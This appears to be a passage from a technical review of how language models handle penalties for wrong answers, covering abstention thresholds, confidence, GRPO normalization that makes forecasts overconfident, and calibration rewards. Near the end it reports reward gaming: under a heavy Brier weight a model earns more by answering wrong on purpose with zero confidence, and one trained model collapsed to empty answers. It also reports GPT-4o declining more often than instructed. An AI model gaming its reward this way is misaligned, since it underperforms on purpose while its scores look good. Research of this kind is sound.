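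Fine-tuning helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when it was also asked to reply in a few words, it went back to answering 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

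Larger models in earlier work were more responsive. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models, all four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored lower than if they had declined every question. Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, though less often than the scoring called for. The models' choices improved when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The complete lack of response to changing payoffs in RiskEval is therefore extreme and unusual.

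### Internal confidence and the decision to decline

Models can use confidence to decide whether to answer without taking payoffs into account. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The models first had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

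GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time. Ten extra points of confidence in the earlier round made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted the decision about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did. In all four models, confidence expressed in words also helped predict the decision, even after accounting for internal confidence. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), so neither captures everything that affects the choice.

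To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it answered. They subtracted its average activity on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones, then added this difference to the model's activity or subtracted it. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7% under the strongest shift toward high confidence. However, the researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to declining. The difference may therefore reflect an inclination to decline as well as confidence in the answer, and changing that inclination would also change how often Gemma declined.

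In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than $T$ percent sure, with $T$ running from 0 to 100. All four declined more as $T$ rose, but not at the right point. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

$$T = 1.8c - 98,$$

where $c$ is its internal confidence in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have $T = c$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already declined half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

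GPT-4o therefore declined too often, whereas the models in RiskEval declined too rarely. The prompts probably account for much of this difference. When Kumaran and colleagues added the fifth option, they falsely warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, and told it that it was better to be safe than sorry. In the threshold experiment, declining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than a score of zero. Gemma rarely declined under the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

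### The same choice as a threshold, a cost and a bet

The strongest evidence that models can respond to payoffs comes from tasks with no option to decline. Smolin and Wilder asked about kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Twelve of their sixteen prompts about each case were the same four decisions in three forms. For a patient who may have kidney disease, for example, the prompt might say to

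- screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10%,
- decide about screening when missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy person, or
- accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise.

Anyone who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at a probability of 10% in all three. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33%.

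GPT-5.6 Terra's estimated switching points were close to the instructed thresholds and varied little between prompts that described a threshold, a cost or a bet. Qwen3 32B's switching points were further from the thresholds, and Gemma 3 4B's were the furthest. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion.

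When the statistical model was fitted to two of the forms and tested on the third, its predictions separated yes from no decisions almost perfectly for the most capable AI models. These models' choices are therefore well described as comparing a single belief with the threshold the payoffs imply. One direct question recovers most of that belief, so the stated probability is also a good measure of it.

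The thresholds were all 33% or lower, so this experiment does not show what the models would do when an action requires 90% confidence. Every prompt also included a request to reason before answering, and both options were ordinary decisions, such as screening or not screening.

### Reading a belief from the point where decisions switch

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested models on problems with known correct probabilities. The models saw a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then judged a new case. In separate conversations, they either reported a probability or chose a label under one of nine pairs of error penalties, which set decision thresholds from 10% to 90%.

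As with bets at different odds, the point where a model switches from yes to no roughly indicates its belief. If it chooses yes at 60%, no at 70% and yes again at 80%, no single belief fits all three choices. The next table gives the share of problems on which each model's decisions switched only once.

| Model | No features | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
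| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, reasoning | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 71% | 45% | 45% |

Reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5.5. Without it, the model's stated probabilities matched its decisions less closely, and its decisions were less consistent even when it had no features to consider and only had to count past outcomes. When given the probability and asked only for the decision, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the better label with reasoning but did so only 87 to 90% of the time without it. Some of its errors without reasoning therefore came from applying the payoffs incorrectly rather than from estimating the probability.

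The comparison uses only problems with a single switch, which makes the inconsistent models look better than they are because it drops their most confused answers. A model's reported probabilities and decisions can also agree while both are wrong. On the five-feature problems, the models that reasoned lost points mainly because their probabilities were inaccurate. These models may have reasonably relied on past cases that matched the new one exactly, whereas the answer the researchers counted as correct depended only on how many features were present.

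### Why the experiments disagree

Capability explains part of the conflict. Smolin and Wilder found steady improvement from weak models to strong ones, Moon's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and many of the models in RiskEval were small or cheap versions. But capability cannot explain all of it, because Gemini 3 Flash did not respond to the penalties in RiskEval, yet with high reasoning effort it chose almost perfectly on the tables of past cases with up to three features. With minimal reasoning it made clearly worse decisions on the same tables, so reasoning effort might explain some of the difference.

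The kind of choice probably matters more. In RiskEval and Moon's experiment, following the payoffs meant withholding an answer, but models tend strongly to answer, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers train and grade them. Choosing whether to screen doesn't conflict with that tendency. Moon's small models were also more sensitive to the threshold when the choice was abstract and no answer was shown. Forecasting is more like the screening task than the quiz, because a forecaster states a probability for every event and someone then acts on it.

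Wording also matters. Smolin and Wilder's prompts present two options on equal terms, while RiskEval asks for a best answer and mentions abstaining in passing. Stating the threshold saves a model from deriving it. GPT-4o responded to an explicit threshold, but Moon's models did not. A direct test would give one strong model the same events and error penalties, once with two ordinary actions and once with the option to decline.

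Forecast users can avoid much of the problem by collecting only the probability and applying the threshold in software. This would have raised the score of every model in RiskEval's hardest test. It works less well when the probabilities are badly calibrated. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then corrected the probabilities it gave using answers already marked right or wrong. With the threshold applied to the corrected probabilities, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%, as they should when errors are penalized more heavily. But when a correction learned on one set of trivia questions was applied to another at a threshold of 75%, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question.

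### Newer models and their guessing rates

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the 15,000 questions had no proper answer because they lacked information or rested on a false premise. The researchers gave each question its own cost for a wrong answer, based on comparisons by AI judges, and charged two points for refusing a question that had an answer. If an error costs $L$ points, answering such a question is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least

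$$\frac{L-2}{1+L}.$$

For an error that costs ten points, this comes to 73%, compared with 91% if refusing were free.

The models never saw these costs, so the benchmark tests whether they recognize risky questions without help. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus and MiMo V2.5 each answered more than 70% of the questions with no extra instruction. With a short hint about refusing, they answered between 49% and 55%, and all four scored better. An instruction to weigh the risk before answering each question improved DeepSeek's and MiMo's scores substantially but barely changed the other two models' scores. A reminder that refusing is possible therefore had a more dependable effect than a request to consider the consequences, which is similar to the pattern in RiskEval's older models.

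Reasoning made these models answer more questions. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 67% of questions, up from 55% without reasoning. It got more of the answerable questions right (77%, up from 61%) but correctly refused fewer of the unanswerable ones (63%, down from 79%). Extra reasoning made GPT-5.5's choices between two labels more consistent, but these results suggest it may not help a model decide when to decline to answer.

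For the strongest models of late 2026, the available evidence is mostly about guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark that tests factual knowledge without letting models search. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, it has 6,000 questions, and its index runs from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. An error therefore subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure. When the benchmark appeared, only three models scored above zero, so most would have scored higher by declining every question.

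Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. The firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Leading models evidently differ widely in how readily they guess. Some guessing is reasonable when the threshold for answering is 50% confidence, because a model that answers questions it is 60% sure of will get 40% of them wrong.

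The meaning of these rates depends on whether the prompt states the penalty. A model that guesses after being told the penalty may be misjudging its knowledge or disregarding the score, while a model that hasn't been told is showing its default habit. Either way, the penalty is the same for every question, so we can't tell from the rates whether GPT-6.2 Astra would guess less if the penalty were nine points.

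## What the size of the reward does during training

Multiplying every reward by ten, as a developer might do to correct careless forecasting, has almost no effect in common training setups, because later steps in the calculation divide the factor of ten out. The size of the reward matters only relative to other terms, such as a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behavior. One popular way of rescaling rewards also distorts the scoring rule, so that training favors overconfident reports over honest ones.

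### Optimizers that cancel the scale

After each batch of forecasts, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each of the model's parameters would raise the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, so is the gradient. An optimizer then decides how far to move each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter, $\hat m$ for recent gradients and $\hat v$ for their squares. Its step is

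$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies $\hat m$ by ten and $\hat v$ by a hundred, so the step stays the same.

The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon$ is zero. The default is $10^{-8}$, so a parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ takes 99% of a full step. Dividing all rewards by a thousand would cut that to 9%. Within a wide range of reward sizes, though, raising the reward won't produce larger steps, so a developer who wants them has to raise the learning rate.

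Changing the reward size partway through training does have a temporary effect. At the default settings, $\hat m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and $\hat v$ the last thousand. If the rewards suddenly grow tenfold, a parameter with a steady gradient takes steps up to about five times as large until $\hat v$ catches up.

Adam cancels a scaling factor only if it applies to the whole reward. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on the negative Brier score plus penalties for malformed answers and for calling tools that do not exist. Dividing only the Brier score by a hundred would make formatting far more important than accuracy in each update, but it would not change the best forecast, because a well-formatted answer can contain any probability. The relative size of a reward for correct answers matters more, because that reward can conflict with calibration.

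### The cost of moving away from earlier behavior

A KL penalty competes directly with the scoring rule. If a model tends to write 50% in a certain kind of passage, the penalty discourages it from learning to write 80% there. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that dividing the whole training objective by the size of the reward leaves one number, the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Doubling only the reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty, and doubling both has no effect.

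*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training. If $\pi_0(r)$ is the probability that the model gives report $r$ before training, $R(r)$ is that report's average reward and $B$ is the weight of the penalty, the new probability is

$$\pi(r) \propto \pi_0(r)\,e^{R(r)/B}.$$

Training makes reports with high rewards more common, but only in proportion to how common they already were. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for this change to control theory in the 2000s. It also notes that a bonus for varied output is a special case in which every answer starts out equally likely.

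Neither paper works through a probability forecast, so what follows is a new calculation based on the formula. Suppose that a model's reports on a certain kind of question initially follow a normal curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and that its best estimate $q$ is accurate, so that a share $q$ of these events happen. The reward is the negative Brier score multiplied by a weight $L$. A report $r$ then earns an average of $-L(r-q)^2$, plus a constant that no report can change. Substituting both into the formula gives

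$$\pi(r) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{L}{B}(r-q)^2\right].$$

This is again a normal curve, and its mean is

$$\frac{m/s^2 + 2Lq/B}{1/s^2 + 2L/B}.$$

The trained model's average report is therefore a weighted average of its old average report $m$ and its best estimate $q$. The weight on $q$ grows with $L/B$. The next table shows the trained model's average report when $m$ is 50% and $q$ is 80%.

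| Reward weight divided by penalty weight ($L/B$) | Old reports varied by 10 points ($s = 0.1$) | Old reports varied by 5 points ($s = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 51% |
| 50 | 65% | 56% |
| 200 | 74% | 65% |
| 500 | 77% | 71% |

With a weak reward, the model keeps reporting close to 50% even though its best estimate is 80%. Multiplying the reward by 50 moves its report most of the way to 80%. A model whose reports vary less needs a larger reward to change them, because it rarely produces the better reports that training could reinforce.

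The calculation ignores the limits of probabilities at 0 and 1. It assumes that training finds the best distribution, that the best estimate stays fixed, and that the penalty always refers to the original model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used a Brier reward with a penalty weight of 0.005, which puts $L/B$ at 200, but regularly reset the reference to the current model. Each reset lets the habit move further. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that several rounds with resets are equivalent to one round against the original model with a weaker penalty. In the example, five full rounds at a ratio of 10 have the same effect as one round at 50, and fifty have the same effect as one at 500. A penalty with resets therefore slows learning more than it limits the final report.

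### Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO, a method that came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024, removes the scale before the optimizer sees it. It applies group normalization, introduced in the first section, to the rewards $R_i$ of several answers to one question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\epsilon}.$$

The result $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If every reward is ten times larger, both the top and bottom of the fraction grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same apart from a negligible effect of $\epsilon$. The advantages have a spread of about one whatever the original rewards were, so larger rewards don't increase the reward's influence relative to a KL penalty, and only changing the penalty's weight alters that balance.

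Groups of two lose the most information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves, for another training method that uses the same normalization, that normalizing two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. Suppose a model reports 70% and 90% for an event that has a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, the 90% report scores 0.08 better than the 70% report if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't, so it scores 0.04 worse on average. After normalization, the 90% report gets an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, averaging +0.4. Training therefore favors 90%, because the large loss now counts no more than the small gain.

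Normalization makes sense in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, because it keeps updates similar in size across questions. Even there, it can cause problems when nearly all the answers are right, because the standard deviation is then very small and dividing by it inflates the update. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of training techniques, found that removing this division made training Qwen3 models on easy problems more stable and effective.

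This problem comes up constantly when a forecaster is consistent. If it reports 69%, 70% and 71% and the event happens, the rewards differ by only about 0.006 from one report to the next. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which converts them to advantages of roughly −1.2, 0 and +1.2, much as it would if the reports had been far apart. Without that division, updates shrink as the reports come to agree.

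### Overconfident forecasts of gene experiments

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested how this affects probability reports. The first test used a toy model that only had to learn frequencies. The model was given 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of yes answers. For each question, the model reported a probability from 1% to 99% and received the log score as its reward.

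They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of CRISPR gene-editing experiments. Biologists had turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model was given the names of one altered gene and 15 marker genes for a cell trait, and reported the chance that the alteration strongly affected that trait. The effect was strong in half of the examples. The test used alterations that the model had not seen in training.

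The researchers compared GRPO with a version that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and with two older methods, RLOO and PPO, that do not divide either. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a separately trained model. The table also shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case.

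| Training method | ECE, toy task | AUROC, toy task | ECE, gene task | AUROC, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the toy task, GRPO drove the report to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and to 1% for every category below it. This explains the size of the error, because rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so a report of 99% is too high by 24 points on average. By the formula from the first section, the average Brier score would be about 0.245, which is barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time and much worse than the 0.167 for honest reports.

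A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this, because all four methods picked the likelier outcome about 75% of the time in the toy task and 67 or 68% of the time in the gene task.

The gene result slightly overstates the harm a careful developer would see. For the three other methods, the researchers tested the checkpoint that earned the highest reward on separate validation questions. They tested GRPO at the same point in training to see where its forecasts ended up, even though its validation reward had started falling much earlier. A developer watching that reward would have stopped sooner. A small KL penalty (weight 0.001) did not prevent the overconfidence.

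### How an honest rule comes to reward exaggeration

The group of four reports from the first section shows how this happens. A model reports 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% for an event that has a 70% chance, and its reward is the negative Brier score. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it doesn't, because the Brier score squares the error, which spreads the rewards for reports above 50% further apart when the event doesn't happen. GRPO therefore divides by a larger number in that case, which shrinks the penalties for overconfidence.

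| Report | Reward above group average if it happens | Reward above group average if it doesn't | Average advantage without dividing | Average advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Before the division, 70% has the highest average. After it, 80% does.

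Bereket and Leskovec give a general version. Let $\sigma_1$ be the typical spread of rewards within a group when the event happens, and $\sigma_0$ the spread when it doesn't. For an event with true chance $p$, GRPO with a large group weights the two outcomes roughly by $p/\sigma_1$ and $(1-p)/\sigma_0$. Honest reporting remains optimal only if the spreads are equal.

When reports are bunched closely around some value $r$, the spread in their rewards depends on how much a small change in the report changes the reward. Raising a report slightly, by $d$, improves the Brier reward by about $2(1-r)d$ if the event happens and worsens it by about $2rd$ if it doesn't. At $r = 0.7$, these come to $0.6d$ and $1.4d$. The rule needs this imbalance to reward honest reports. If the event happens 70% of the time, the gain and the loss each contribute $0.42d$ on average, so raising the report has no net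 benefit. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equally large, so raising the report increases the average reward because the gain occurs more often.

The report that training favors, $r^*$, satisfies

$$\frac{r^*}{1-r^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

When the true chance is 70% and the reports are bunched at 70%, both fractions on the right equal 7/3, and the favored report is about 84%. The favored report then rises to 93%, 97%, and so on as the reports follow it, without settling before 100%. This fits the toy model's reports of 99%. If $p$ is below 50%, the same formula moves the reports toward zero.

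The bias is barely visible at the start of training. For reports bunched at 50%, the two spreads are equal and the favored report is the correct 70%. Bereket and Leskovec also found no bias for a model that chose evenly among all reports from 1% to 99%. The bias appeared when they simulated reports concentrated near the truth, and it grew as the reports became more extreme. A short trial run might therefore not reveal it.

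Switching to another scoring rule would not help. Bereket and Leskovec trained only on the log score, but their calculations showed the same pattern for the Brier score, and they expected it for strictly proper rules in general. A short argument supports that expectation, at least for smooth rules and closely bunched reports. If an event has a 70% chance, 70% is the best report only if the gain from reporting slightly more when the event happens and the loss when it doesn't are in the ratio 3 to 7. Any rule that rewards honest reports needs this imbalance, and the division removes it.

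Adam also divides by a measure of size, but it doesn't cause this distortion because its running average covers many steps. Those steps include many questions that resolved yes and many that resolved no, so both outcomes share nearly the same divisor. GRPO instead calculates a new divisor for each question after the outcome is known.

### Questions with several possible answers

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions such as which of eight candidates will win an election. If the best estimate gives outcome $k$ a probability $q_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards when $k$ occurs, then in a large group normalization makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

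$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}.$$

With more than two outcomes, the forecast can become overconfident, become flatter, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

For example, three candidates have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. A model's reports are close to these values and differ only in the probability they give the favorite, with the rest split evenly between the rivals. Under the Brier score, a slightly higher number for the favorite gains three units of reward if the favorite wins and loses two if either rival wins. The average change is zero ($0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 \times 2$), so the honest report is best. After normalization, the gain and the loss are the same size, but the loss is more frequent. Training then favors a flatter forecast of about 31% for the favorite and 35% for each rival, which wrongly ranks the favorite last.

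Ye and colleagues also prove that the missing information cannot be recovered from the normalized rewards. Suppose a developer triples the reward, positive or negative, whenever the answer is yes. A model that believes yes is 70% likely would then earn the most on average by reporting 87.5% instead of 70%. But GRPO would produce the same advantages as before, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, because tripling all the rewards in a group cancels out when GRPO normalizes them.

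To test the effect, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved events from Polymarket. For each event, the model searched an archive of news published up to a given date, read articles, and assigned a probability to every possible outcome. It made 16 attempts per question. Training used the Adam optimizer and no KL penalty. The researchers trained with and without the division under two reward rules and compared the results on later events. For questions with several outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2.

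| Reward in training | Divided by spread? | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The model's Brier score was 0.731 before training, and giving every outcome an equal probability would have scored 0.771. After training with a log reward and normalization, the model did slightly worse than equal probabilities would have, although the reward was meant to improve its probabilities.

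The first two rows overstate the effect on the forecasts themselves. Each unusable answer received the worst possible score of 2, and the normalized model produced 121 of them. Removing these answers narrows the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the log runs, where both models produced few unusable answers, the gap remains about 0.09. When the researchers compared only the questions that both models had answered properly, removing normalization still improved both scores significantly.

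The damage was again hard to see in accuracy. The division did not significantly change how often the model gave the highest probability to the right outcome. The difference came mainly from calibration, and the distortion in these runs was overconfidence, though the theory allows others. The experiment does not fully match the theory, because the formula assumes that every forecast in a group rests on the same evidence, while the 16 attempts could each have found different articles.

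These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. But the distortion comes from how training converts rewards into updates, so a more capable model trained the same way should be at risk of it too. The experiments don't show which normalization the leading developers use for forecasting.

### Training choices that keep the scoring rule intact

Turtel, Franklin and their co-authors had found the same problem a few months before Bereket and Leskovec published. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts on later questions were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. For instance, the model gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event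 with Emmanuel Macron. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%.

Extreme forecasts are not wrong in themselves, since some questions have nearly certain answers, and the effect on overall scores was modest.

| Training on 10,000 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.214 |
| GRPO | 0.210 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.206 |
| ReMax | 0.197 |

Even standard GRPO did slightly better than the untrained model here, although it severely damaged calibration in the gene task. The length of training may explain much of the difference. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in chronological order, while Bereket and Leskovec went through their data 16 times, and the distortion compounds as the reports become more extreme.

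ReMax, the most accurate method, subtracts a learned prediction of the reward and does not divide by the spread of rewards. Its lead over the modified GRPO can't be attributed to this way of adjusting the reward alone, because the researchers also doubled its learning rate. With AdamW, the variant of Adam they used, doubling the learning rate would have roughly doubled the size of its steps, while doubling the reward would not have.

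Removing the division caused some of the modified model's answers to switch into Chinese mid-sentence or break down into fragments. For a longer run that added 100,000 generated questions, the researchers introduced "guard-rails" that took away reward for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. They also limited the length of each batch's gradient to 1. The Brier score also helps keep updates stable, because a single forecast can lose at most one point. With the guard-rails, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges. After training on the larger set, the modified GRPO reached a Brier score of 0.197 and an ECE of 0.050, compared with 0.118 for the untrained model.

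Limiting the gradient could in principle bring back some of the distortion. If a batch contained a single question and the limit always applied, a heavily penalized miss would move the model no further than a small success, as happens under normalization. Averaging over many questions before applying the limit should make this effect small, but very large rewards would trigger the limit more often, which could make training slightly worse.

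Turtel and colleagues also left out the division in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules. A developer who wants updates of a steady size could instead follow Liu and colleagues, who recommend subtracting each group's own average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They tested this on mathematics, not forecasting. A large batch includes questions that resolved yes and others that resolved no, so one outcome would hardly change the divisor, and the honest report should remain close to the best one. The overall size of the reward would still cancel out.

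Subtracting the group's average is harmless only when each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the range of human answers to opinion questions. Part of the reward penalized an answer for matching the others in its group. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model toward the majority answer every time, even without the division, because subtracting the average made the answers in each group compete. The squared error relative to human opinion rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method lowered it to 0.08. The same problem could affect a forecaster that gets a bonus for disagreeing with the other forecasts in its group.

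## Weighing calibration against correct answers in the training reward

A model that forecasts whether an event will happen chooses only a probability. A model asked who will win an election must also choose an answer, and state how likely that answer is to be right. In that case, a training reward for calibration competes with the reward for being right. If the calibration reward is too large, the model can get a higher total reward by deliberately answering hard questions wrong.

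### Correctness minus the Brier score

Developers usually train reasoning models with one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, so it gives the model no reason to say 60% rather than 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty and called the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

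$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

At 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where answering each question requires combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to guess. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it and then gave a confidence level. The table shows results on HotpotQA with both paragraphs included, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

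| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. RLCR training on mathematics problems reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence of 90% or more nearly every time.

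The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The benefit varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

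### When a wrong answer pays better

A developer who wants better calibration might multiply the Brier penalty by a weight $k$. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right has an average Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$, so it expects to earn

$$p - kp(1-p).$$

The slope of this expression, $1-k+2kp$, is smallest at $p=0$, where it equals $1-k$. The expected reward therefore rises with $p$ everywhere only if $k$ is at most 1. If $k$ is larger, there is a range of $p$ in which the expected reward falls as the model's answers get better.

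| Brier weight $k$ | Honest attempt, 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance | 70% chance | Giving up pays better below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.375 | 0.595 | never |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | never |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.26 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −0.14 | 75% |

At $k=2$, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success receives an average reward of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives exactly zero, so it's the better choice. The confidence report is still honest, since the answer is certain to be wrong, but the model has given up a 30% chance of answering correctly to make that report accurate.

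The limit on $k$ is 1 because, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns nothing. Above that limit, the Brier penalty on the correct answer is larger than the reward for being correct, so the wrong answer earns more.

Changing $k$ changes which behavior earns the most reward, whereas the overall size of the reward often cancels out in training. In the extreme case, the reward is the Brier score alone. When Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model on that reward, its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which brought its Brier score and ECE to 0.00.

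Applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer avoided the collapse, because training could not directly reinforce a bad answer for its calibration. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But the confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one only 53% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR.

### What a doubled Brier weight did

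In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these incentives on three small models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They used HotpotQA, a version of it with missing paragraphs, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and were trained without group normalization.

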